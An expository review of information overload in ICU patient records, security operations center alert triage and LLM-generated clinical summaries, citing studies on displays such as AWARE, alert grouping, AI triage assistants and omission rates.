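Manor-Shulman, Beyene and colleagues (2008), in *Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness*, counted the items that staff documented in a children's ICU from 2000 to 2005. The median was 1,348 items per patient per day. The daily figure rose by 26% over the study, from 1,165 to 1,471. It reached 2,354 for children on machines that did the work of the heart or lungs. A physician with 12 typical patients would have about 16,000 new items each morning, which would take four and a half hours to read at one per second.

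People enter much of this data by hand. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018) reports that staff, mainly nurses, made 633 to 689 manual entries in a 12-hour ICU shift, or about one a minute. Bedside monitors produce far more data. *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research* describes a hospital system whose monitors could send up to 892 channels of data every one to five seconds.

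Physicians use only a small part of the information in a patient's record. For *Data utilization for medical decision making at the time of patient admission*, physicians in three ICUs reported which information they had used to diagnose and treat 408 new patients. They named 51 kinds, with a median of 11 per patient, but only four kinds were named for more than half of the patients. For a patient with the median 11, a screen limited to those four would omit at least seven that the physician used. Woods and colleagues' account of context would predict this result. The reports may be incomplete, because physicians may not remember everything that influenced them.

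### Copied notes

Physicians write daily progress notes that interpret the data for colleagues, but much of the text comes from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analyzed 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the note's own author and half from other people. In an earlier ICU study, *Prevalence of copied information by attendings and residents in critical care* (2013), residents (physicians in training) copied 55% of the information between notes and attendings (senior physicians) copied 61%. Individual attendings ranged from 41% to 82%. No patient characteristic explained attendings' copying, so it probably depends more on habit than on the case.

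Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, a study of 60,127 notes from one ICU. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the notes' median length grew from 9,196 to 11,092 characters. Attendings wrote much shorter notes, and the copied share of their notes did not change. The three studies define copying differently, so their percentages do not form a single trend.

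Grattan and colleagues also checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against drug records, X-ray reports and orders. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes, and 521 errors in all. One note said "No new imaging," copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. Like the early reports on the Cluster satellites, the statement was probably accurate when first written. Software that summarizes a chart may pass such errors on.

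The 86% figure may be too high. Omissions made up 61% of the errors, but the single reviewer masked everything except the copied text, so some of the missing items may have been elsewhere in the note. Outdated statements made up 11% of the errors. They were the only type that became more common as the copied share rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22).

### Missed test results

Outside the ICU, data often reach clinicians as messages. A full-time primary care physician reviews about 930 blood-test results and 60 pathology or imaging reports a week, according to a hospital study cited in *Prioritization of Free-Text Clinical Documents*. The same paper reports that clinicians do not follow up on 8% to 26% of abnormal outpatient results in time.

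*The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* describes a 2013 survey by Singh and colleagues of nearly 2,600 primary care clinicians about alerts in their electronic records. In that survey, 87% said the number of alerts was excessive, 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively, and 30% said they had personally missed results in a way that delayed care. An earlier survey at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, found that almost a third of primary care clinicians had seen at least one such delay in the previous two weeks.

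Both surveys relied on clinicians' own reports, and neither shows that the volume of messages caused the delays. Investigations of individual cases offer better evidence. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of such investigations at Veterans Affairs, describes a clinician who received more than 200 notifications in one day while covering for a colleague and missed an abnormal result. Another clinician processed several results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and did not order the follow-up colonoscopy.

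In other cases, the message went to someone who was away, so a better display would not have helped. For example, biopsy results went only to a clinician on maternity leave. Where volume was the problem, irrelevant messages contributed to it. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports that clinicians in focus groups at two Veterans Affairs facilities complained of many alerts unrelated to abnormal results.

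### One patient on three screens

Electronic records often keep the arrangement of the paper files they replaced, with separate sections for nurses' charts, laboratory results and drugs. Suppose a man weighing 60 kilograms is recovering from surgery. His record contains the following data, with each row on its own screen.

| Screen | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' chart: urine output | 70 ml an hour | 45 ml an hour | 30 ml an hour |
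| Laboratory: creatinine | 0.8 mg/dl | 1.0 mg/dl | 1.3 mg/dl |
| Drugs: ketorolac | Not prescribed | Started | Continued |

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Many laboratories would not flag a value of 1.3, because it is just within the normal range for men, but a rise from 0.8 in two days suggests a kidney injury. Urine output of 30 milliliters an hour is the lowest that physicians usually accept for someone of his weight. Ketorolac is a painkiller that can reduce blood flow to the kidneys.

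To suspect the drug, a physician has to notice the fall on the first screen, remember it while finding the creatinine trend on the second, and then look on the third for something that started at about the right time. No screen prompts the physician to open the next. A reorganized record could plot all three on one time axis, so the drug's start date lines up with the changes.

Designers still have to decide which data belong together. If they group the data by organ system, they will put urine and creatinine under the kidneys, but may put a painkiller under the nervous system and blood pressure under the heart. Yet some painkillers and drops in blood pressure are common causes of kidney failure. A screen built around the question "Why is this patient making less urine?" could show all four, but only if the designers had foreseen the question.

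### AWARE in a simulation

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota developed AWARE (Ambient Warning and Response Evaluation), a reorganized patient record for intensive care. *Novel Representation of Clinical Information in the ICU* (Pickering, Herasevich and colleagues, 2010) describes early work on interfaces meant to reduce information overload. AWARE extracts data from the hospital's ordinary record and arranges them on one page by organ system, with colors showing severity, according to *Validation of Computerized Automatic Calculation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score*. An overview shows each patient as a box placed where their bed is in the unit, and clicking a box opens that patient's details.

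The developers first tested their interface in a simulation with 20 ICU physicians. Each physician reviewed the records of eight patients, four with the new interface and four with the standard record. The researchers told the physicians that the patient was bleeding and asked them set questions about the case. The physicians also rated how demanding the task was on a standard 0-to-100 scale. The table gives the medians.

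| | Standard record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Task load | 58 | 38.8 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Errors per physician | 2 | 0.5 |

The new interface saved 52 seconds on the first patient and 58 on the fourth, so its advantage did not fade as physicians got used to the task. But four patients are too few to rule out a novelty effect that would wear off over months.

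The new interface both rearranged the data and removed about 90% of them, so we cannot tell which change helped. Either is plausible, since physicians in Moacdieh and Sarter's experiment also noticed less when records were more cluttered. The questions concerned a known problem, and the designers had chosen the data to suit ICU physicians' needs, so physicians probably did not much miss the other 900 data points. To test the risk that worries Woods and colleagues, the researchers would have needed patients for whom the decisive item was among those left out. They could then have counted how many physicians went back to the full record.

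### AWARE in daily use

*The implementation of clinician designed, human-centered electronic medical record viewer* (2015) reports a trial in four working ICUs from April to July 2012. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new system at different times in random order. Researchers can then compare units that have switched with those that have not, and each unit before and after its switch. Observers timed how long clinicians spent gathering data before the morning round, when the team reviews each patient.

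The time per patient fell from 12 minutes to 9, which would save 36 minutes on a round of 12 patients. Clinicians also found the work less difficult and less mentally demanding. Fierce Healthcare's *Mayo Clinic uses analytics to filter out meaningless data for ICU physicians* reports Mayo's larger claim that the approach gives physicians an extra hour a day for bedside care. At three minutes saved per patient, a physician would need 20 patients to save an hour. The trial measured speed and opinions, not whether clinicians noticed more or overlooked less. It was also too short to determine whether the gains came from the novelty of the approach.

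Mayo then received about $16 million from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, to develop AWARE and introduce it elsewhere. CMS hired Abt Associates to evaluate the project independently, and the firm's *Evaluation of Hospital-Setting HCIA Awards* (2016) describes a mixed reception. Physicians at Mayo's main hospital generally thought that AWARE saved time and presented the most relevant information. For example, they could see a patient's fluid balance over the past seven days with one click. Respiratory therapists liked seeing only what concerned them. But most nurses regarded AWARE as a physician's tool and did not adopt it, and older physicians often kept to their old methods.

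Some lists of drugs and orders on the AWARE screen were out of date, so clinicians had to check them in the underlying system. In the kidney patient example, a drug list without Tuesday's new painkiller would omit the only clue to the cause. The screen would also look complete, which could encourage premature closure.

AWARE was also hard to introduce outside the Mayo system. Of three partner hospitals, one introduced it fairly fully, one used it briefly on a small scale, and one failed to get it working during the award. These hospitals had fewer technical staff and incompatible computer systems, and one lost the physician who had promoted the project. The two other Mayo hospitals adopted it more readily, using a version that the main hospital had already tested.

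### Did patients do better?

Olchanski, Dziadzko and colleagues (2017), in *Can a Novel ICU Data Display Positively Affect Patient Outcomes and Save Lives?*, compared 983 patients treated in four Mayo ICUs in 2010, before the AWARE display was in use, with 856 treated there in 2014. Deaths in the hospital fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ICU and severity of illness, the odds of death in 2014 were 0.45 times those in 2010. After adjustment, hospital stays were also 37% shorter and charges 30% lower.

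The result for deaths therefore depends on the adjustment. The 2014 patients were much sicker by the severity score, averaging 62.8 against 49.1, yet fewer of them were on ventilators (40% against 54%). Olchanski and colleagues suggest that physicians had turned to gentler forms of breathing support. Alternatively, staff may have recorded signs of illness more completely in 2014, which would raise the scores and exaggerate the benefit.

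Much else may have changed in a hospital over four years. AWARE also came with checklists, reminders and shared task lists, so even if it helped, the layout might have contributed little. Olchanski and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove causation and advise caution about the size of the effects.

Abt Associates made a stronger comparison by taking the change in Medicare patients' outcomes at the five hospitals that used AWARE and subtracting the change at similar hospitals without it. They found no significant effect between 2013 and 2015 on average spending, readmissions or emergency visits within 30 days of discharge. Median spending per patient fell by about $1,093, but hospital stays became 1.1 days longer relative to the comparison hospitals, and the evaluators found no explanation in their data.

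Both findings on length of stay can be correct. Suppose the average stay falls from 12 days to 9 at a hospital that adopts the display and from 12 to 8 at similar hospitals. A before-and-after study of the first hospital would show a 3-day improvement. The evaluators' method subtracts the change at the similar hospitals, which gives (9 − 12) − (8 − 12) = +1 day, a relative increase. The studies also covered different patients and hospitals, so the difference in method may be only part of the explanation.

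The evaluation has its own weaknesses. Mayo's medical ICU was already using AWARE routinely in 2012, which may have made the before and after periods harder to tell apart. Abt Associates warn that their samples were small and that the lack of a significant result does not mean there was no effect. They did not report deaths, so their results do not test the claim that AWARE saved lives. Former patients of the Mayo hospitals reported fewer physical limitations and more satisfaction with their care than patients elsewhere, but the two groups were not well matched and nobody had surveyed patients beforehand.

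The contrast with the original hopes is clearer for savings. CMS's *Health Care Innovation Awards* projected savings of $81 million over three years. Abt Associates estimated savings of $4.3 million, with a 90% interval from $10.2 million in savings to $1.6 million in extra costs. This estimate covers only Medicare, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

The most favorable results thus come from Mayo staff testing a Mayo product, which the clinic's venture arm licensed. Olchanski and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. Developers have good reasons to study their own tools, but they are also likely to have the most skilled users and the best technical support, as Mayo's main hospital did.

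### Other displays for intensive care

Reviews generally find that graphical displays improve speed and accuracy. According to HealthExec's summary of the 2018 dashboard review that recounts Singh's survey, dashboards reduced the time clinicians spent gathering data, cut errors and improved adherence to guidelines. There is less evidence that they benefit patients. The review cites an analysis of health information technology in hospitals that could draw no conclusion about the technology's effect on deaths, length of stay or cost.

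*A Review of Visual Representations of Physiologic Data* notes that earlier reviews focused on short-term monitoring and neglected displays of longer trends. This gap is significant because the kidney patient's readings changed over three days without looking alarming at any single moment.

One new kind of monitor replaces numbers and waveforms with an animated avatar whose appearance reflects the patient's vital signs. In the laboratory study *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, anesthesia staff watched several patients for 10 seconds, then recalled the condition of the two critical ones after the screen went dark. With the avatars, they remembered four more vital signs and rated the workload 6 points lower, after only a short video introduction. These are gains in perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Staff may take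 in more readings without getting better at working out how they are related.

In a later simulation, clinicians using a display for reviewing a whole ICU finished faster and reported a much lower task load than with the standard record, but they did not make significantly fewer errors.

Hospitals can test systems like AWARE by assigning whole teams or units at random, as Mayo did in 2012, although Olchanski and colleagues argue that researchers cannot test such systems in traditional randomized trials. *Integration of an Intensive Care Unit Visualization Dashboard (i-Dashboard)* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a cluster-randomized trial of this kind, which studied a dashboard for ward rounds in Taiwan. Measuring an effect on deaths would take many more patients than these trials of working practices usually include. CMS expected AWARE's stepped-wedge study to enroll more than 10,000.

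Designers may not need to choose in advance which data to show. *Graphical Presentations of Clinical Data in a Learning Electronic Medical Record* describes a system that learns which data ICU physicians look at and highlights what seems most relevant for each patient. If the other data stay on the screen, a physician can still find an item that the software ranked low. But software trained on physicians' habits will also repeat what they tend to overlook. If they seldom check the drug list when urine output falls, the software is unlikely to highlight a painkiller that could be causing the drop.

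## How do security analysts handle more alerts and logs than they can investigate?

Security analysts watch an organization's computers for intruders. Unlike a physician reviewing a patient's record, they often have to work out which machine and person a warning concerns before they can judge it. They also face attackers who try to make their activity look like ordinary work.

### From log to investigation

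Security analysts work in a security operations center (SOC). Firewalls, servers and laptops record their activity in logs, and intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with descriptions of known attacks. A program called a SIEM (security information and event management) collects all this in one place. Engineers and analysts write rules for the SIEM that combine related signals, such as a hundred failed sign-ins just before a successful one, into an alarm.

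Many security operations centers divide the work among tiers of analysts, according to *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, quickly sorting them into those to investigate and those to set aside. They pass on whatever is beyond their skill or responsibility to tier 2 analysts, who work out how far an attack has spread and may block traffic or disable an account. Large centers may have further tiers that hunt for undetected attacks.

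Software has to combine or discard most alerts before analysts see them, because there are too many to investigate individually. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (*99% False Positives*, 2022), those who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centers with fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift every day, would have less than six seconds per alert.

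### Following one alert

Suppose a university's security analysts get an alert that a campus computer has connected to a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on someone's computer reachable from the internet. An intruder can use a tunnel to control a machine from outside, but a student can also use one to show friends a project.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the lookups that analysts make for such alerts. Two of the researchers worked as tier 1 analysts at a large university during the 14-month study. The answers in the table are invented.

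| What the analyst needs to know | Where they look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outside address known to be malicious? | Services that rate internet addresses | No reports |
| Which internal address connected to it? | SIEM | One address, at 14:05 |
| Which device had that address at 14:05? | Records of temporary network addresses | A laptop |
| Whose device is it? | Device register | A student's |

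Analysts must make the last three lookups one at a time, because each depends on the answer before it. They copy a value from one browser tab, paste it into the next and wait. Banstola and colleagues found that this copying, pasting and waiting took most of the time, and that deciding whether the alert mattered took only a small part.

Even with all four answers, the analyst has no proof that the tunnel is harmless. Analysts at this university closed such alerts because they knew that students there often run tunnels. If the device register had named a payroll server, the same alert would have been a good reason to escalate. This is another case of context sensitivity, but the context is harder to supply. In Woods and colleagues' example of the closed valve, a computer connected to the plant could have supplied most of it. Here, the analysts knew the deciding fact, but no system they could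 query contained it.

### Why many alerts are true but harmless

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers in six industries. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that they could not see enough of the network they were protecting. One manager's center had no full inventory of devices. Five interviewees worried about large volumes of unfiltered, uncorrelated alert data, but none considered false positives a major problem.

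Alahmadi and colleagues' survey seemed to contradict this. Fourteen of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 people at seven centers, and one interviewee said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives."

The interviews suggest that much of the disagreement is about words. Some analysts reserve "false alarm" for an alert with no real security event behind it. They use *benign trigger* when the rule correctly detects an activity but the activity has a legitimate reason. One center received a flood of correct alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many customers ran. Another team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99%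 consisted mostly of benign triggers.

A better rule could prevent the false alarms at one company that sells a "drop table," a phrase that is also a database command attackers use, but it could not prevent the Java alerts, because that rule already works correctly. Analysts can write an exception for activity they know to be legitimate, but this filter will also benefit an attacker who takes over an exempted machine.

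The two studies also asked different questions, and a problem can be frequent without seeming serious. Both were small, and the researchers recruited many of the participants through personal contacts, so neither shows how common these views are.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, or about 79,000 a day. The center had reports of 227 real attacks dating back to 2002. Even if all 227 had occurred in the four years of the alert data, there would have been about 500,000 alerts per attack. A research center with thousands of servers and a partly open network may attract more probing than most organizations, so the ratio may be lower elsewhere.

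### Information that analysts had but did not find

Analysts may also miss recorded context. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts six past cases from their own center, with their everyday tools and access. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and to explain why.

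The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances, or 83%, but gave a correct explanation in only 22 of those 60. An analyst who called every case harmless would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were harmless. For the two real threats, which security tools had already blocked, 19 of the 24 decisions were right, four were wrong and one was missing.

Analysts could explain their judgments much more often in some cases than in others. In one case, a scheduled scan for security weaknesses had set off 15 alerts. All 12 analysts recognized it as harmless, and eight explained why, helped by a database that listed the role of the machine running the scan. In another, a firewall rule allowed certain traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts judged this harmless, but only one explained it correctly, and some said it just felt normal. Relying on that feeling is usually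 useful, but it could fail against an intruder who imitates normal activity.

Many analysts said afterward that information had been missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database, which illustrates the data availability paradox. The three best performers had different backgrounds but similar methods. They checked several log fields, compared them with the database and looked for related events.

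The limit of five minutes per case may have made the analysts look worse than they are, since it left them little time to explain their reasoning carefully. The grading was also partly subjective, and the three graders initially agreed on 82% of their judgments. The study covers a single center, but it is one of the few to test analysts on real cases.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card records from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. A 2014 Senate Commerce Committee staff report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers entered Target's network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then moved to the payment system.

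| Date in 2013 | What the attackers did | What warnings Target received |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Entered the network | None reported |
| November 15–28 | Tested card-stealing software on a small number of checkout terminals | Around November 28, antivirus software flagged a server |
| November 30 | Installed software to send the stolen data out | A malware detection system from the company FireEye raised an urgent alert about the same server |
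| December 2–3 | Updated that software twice and began sending data out | FireEye raised more urgent alerts |
| December 12 | Still had access to the network | The US Department of Justice contacted Target |

The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary," which did not indicate what the software did. But the system had also identified the outside servers that would receive the stolen data. It could have deleted the software automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is not unusual, because a mistaken deletion could disrupt the business. They also report that Target's security team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The failure therefore came after detection and the first sorting.

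Nobody has established publicly why the team in Minneapolis did not act. The committee's staff thought the team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Later writers have been less cautious. *CORTEX*, a 2025 paper on automated triage, uses the breach to illustrate the danger of "drowning in noise." The Senate report cannot confirm that explanation because it does not say how many other alerts the team was handling.

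### Grouping alerts into incidents

Software can group alerts that share a machine, user or outside address within a set period, so that analysts investigate one incident instead of many alerts. At Target, this would have grouped the antivirus warning with the FireEye alerts. Two independent tools flagging the same server is stronger evidence than one, but someone would still have had to act on the incident.

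Grouping alerts into cases clearly reduces the number of decisions. Moosmann and colleagues' six cases contained 24 alerts, based on more than 30,000 logged events. But grouping does not supply the missing context. The developers' traffic was already grouped into one case with four alerts, and 11 of the 12 analysts still failed to explain it. The activity of an attacker who changes machines and accounts may also be split across several groups, and a long time window may merge an attack with unrelated activity.

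DeepCASE, which Thijs van Ede and colleagues presented in 2022, groups alerts by the events that preceded them on the same machine. Analysts judge a few examples from each group, and the software applies their verdicts to similar alerts. Its developers reported that this cut manual work by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases, which would be fewer than 100 in a stream of 10 million events. The result depends on the analysts' verdicts being right, because the software copies a mistake about one example to the rest of the group.

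### Graphs of causes and effects

Computers can record which program started another, which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. Software can link these records in a causal graph. Starting from an alert, an analyst can follow the links backward to see what led to it, and forward to see what else it may have affected.

Suppose two computers raise the same alert because PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, has contacted an outside address. The company's update program started PowerShell on computer A, and a Word document from an email started it on computer B. The graphs for the two alerts differ because they show what started PowerShell.

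NoDoze, a system that Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues presented in 2019, uses such graphs to rank alerts by how unusual their history is. A simplified version of the calculation is:

anomaly score = 1 − (frequency of step 1 × frequency of step 2 × …)

Here the frequency of a step is how often the organization's programs take that step in the same situation.

| Step | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
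| The first program runs | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It starts PowerShell | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| PowerShell contacts an outside address | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anomaly score | 0.64 | 0.99975 |

Computer B ranks first. The formula needs a correction for chain length, because a chain of ten ordinary steps, each with a frequency of 0.9, scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, slightly more than computer A.

The developers tested NoDoze on 364 alerts. They estimated that it would remove 84% of false alarms and save more than 90 hours of investigation a week. They calculated these savings without timing analysts at work.

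*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that ranking by frequency fails when attackers use legitimate system commands. The paper introduces a competing system, so its comparison may be biased, but the objection follows from the formula. An intruder who takes control of the update program on computer A produces a chain of common steps, which gets a low score. A student's first tunnel may be harmless but get a high score because it is rare.

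### What analysts ask language models

Language models can read logs and reports that older tools could not interpret. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, analysts mostly wanted to understand a command. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Use was voluntary and very uneven, and one analyst sent about 600 queries.

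Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to make sense of evidence but make the decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, also reports that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. This may be partly because the model had no access to the company's security systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it was in a poor position to judge a case. The researchers did not measure whether its answers were correct or saved time.

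### An assistant that makes the lookups

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that can do the lookups itself. It runs on the university's own computers, can read data but not change it, and drafts a report at the end. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those alerts.

Analysts hardly used the assistant at first. In the first four weeks they ran three alerts through it, and they hesitated to accept correct results when it presented them as text. The researchers then had the assistant attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Use rose, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 reports. Screenshots let an analyst verify a result without repeating the lookup, but they do not show whether the assistant should have looked somewhere else.

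Analysts kept some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in 67%. The table compares the verdicts.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 26 alerts from uncertain to harmless, and 15 of these were about Cloudflare tunnels. The assistant had made the lookups, but its instructions did not include the fact that tunnels were common on campus. A designer could add this fact, but would then have to find and update many others like it.

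The first row is the most worrying, because analysts accepted all 38 verdicts of "harmless." No independent analyst reinvestigated the alerts, so it is unclear whether the assistant was right every time or analysts trusted it too readily. Analysts did check some of its work, and one caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from.

### Speed and accuracy

The study's evidence on speed is encouraging but weak, because the times for manual work are the analysts' own estimates and analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant. One analyst closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated that a typical alert took about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with the assistant and estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant reduced the time by 30% to 50%.

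Controlled evidence on security assistants comes mainly from the companies that sell them. In a randomized trial that Microsoft reported in 2024, experienced analysts worked 22% faster and 7% more accurately with its assistant. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a customer's impression, but Microsoft designed the tasks and sells the product. Other companies advertise complete automated investigations and large gains in speed, according to *CORTEX*. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that vendors increasingly market autonomous tools, but there is little research on how practitioners use them.

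*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an investigation agent on 794 cases. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alerts. It dismissed 83% of the false alerts about incorrect settings but only 61% of those about password guessing. The paper compares these results with rates for human analysts of 85% to 90% for attacks and 70% to 80% for false alerts. The comparison was not controlled, because the human rates came from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases.

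About 60% of the test cases were real attacks, which is far more than most centers see. One practitioner in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey said that about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include 100 attacks, and an agent this accurate would handle them as follows:

- It would pass on 97 attacks and about 2,630 harmless alerts, so fewer than 4% of the alerts reaching analysts would be real.
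- It would close about 7,270 alerts, including 3 attacks.

Analysts would have 73% fewer alerts to investigate, but they would have trouble finding the three missed attacks. If they rechecked 1,500 of the closed alerts at random, there would be about a 50% chance of finding none of the three.

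## What do machine-written summaries leave out?

The assistant that drafted reports for the university's security analysts summarized its lookups, and the analysts judged alerts partly from those summaries. Language models now also summarize hospital records, research papers and other long documents. A summary can contain inventions, which researchers usually call hallucinations. It can also distort what the record contains or omit something the reader needed.

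The table illustrates these errors with the surgical patient whose kidney readings worsened after he started taking the painkiller ketorolac.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What the record contains | How a reader could find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing | "A kidney scan on Tuesday was normal." | No scan | Look for the scan report |
| Distorting | "Urine output has been steady at about 48 ml an hour." | 70, 45 and 30 ml an hour | Check the nurses' chart |
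| Omitting | "His creatinine is 1.3, which is within the normal range." | A rise from 0.8 in two days, and a new painkiller | Reread the whole record |

Omission is the hardest error to see because the reader has no sentence to check. The last sentence in the table is true, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can agree with its source throughout and still lack a decision, quantity or condition that the reader needs to understand it.

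An invented scan is an error for every reader, but whether the missing painkiller is an error depends on the reader's question. It matters to a kidney specialist but not to a surgeon checking the wound. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) studied a summarizing tool that gave the model the same fixed instructions for every user, although emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things. One physician complained that a summary omitted the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes the tool had summarized.

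### Omissions in medical notes

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had a language model write medical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the instructions or the workflow. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

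| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages make omissions and inventions look closer in frequency than they were, because one is a share of the notes and the other a share of the much longer transcripts. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as inventions, and major omissions more than three times as common as major inventions. The 3.45% also understates the loss, because much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note. If 40 of the average transcript's 110 sentences mattered, the model left out about 3.8 of those 40, or nearly 10%.

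These totals include versions that the researchers tried and rejected. The researchers were also testing their own system, as they worked at the company Tortus AI, according to an early draft by Asgari and colleagues. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinical notes written by people also contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

Several hospitals have compared model-written documents directly with physicians' own. The table gives reviewers' scores for completeness, out of 5.

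| Documents | Written by a model | Written by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, San Francisco (average) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Discharge summaries, the Netherlands (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Emergency department handoff notes (average) | 4.00 | 4.16 |

The first row comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in which 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent but contained more errors, an average of 2.9 per summary compared with 1.8 in the physicians' summaries. The reviewers rated the two about equal in overall quality and judged the potential for harm to be low for both.

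*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week at a Dutch hospital. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15, because the model's greater conciseness offset its lower completeness. The total therefore counts a wordy paragraph as heavily as a missing diagnosis. The difference was clearer in reviewers' trust, as at least one of the two reviewers would not rely on 43 of the model's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians'.

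The handoff scores come from *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, where the gap in completeness was small. The difference went the other way in *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, where GPT-4's letters scored higher than junior clinicians' for the information they provided and lower for conciseness. The more concise writer tended to provide less information, so some of the gap may depend on how long a summary designers ask for.

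Early tools also left things out because they could process only a limited amount of text. In Kahl and colleagues' study, ten physicians commenting on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and erroneous information 5 times, and complained about technical limits 27 times. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including the summary itself. Newer models can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

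Summaries still leave things out when that limit is removed. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize 25 hospital stays. Separate software then proposed ten sentences from each patient's record that the summary did not cover, and two clinicians independently judged whether each omission mattered. At least one clinician said that 141 of the 250 mattered, or 5.6 per summary. Both said that 71 mattered, or 2.8 per summary, and they disagreed about the other 70.

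The clinicians judged only the proposed sentences, so the summaries may have had other omissions. On the other hand, each proposal came with a short machine-written explanation, which may have influenced the clinicians' judgments. Lin and colleagues did not run the same test on summaries written by physicians, who might have left out just as much.

Most of these systems, even in the studies from 2026, are older than the best models now available. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, and only one study analyzed the risks to patients.

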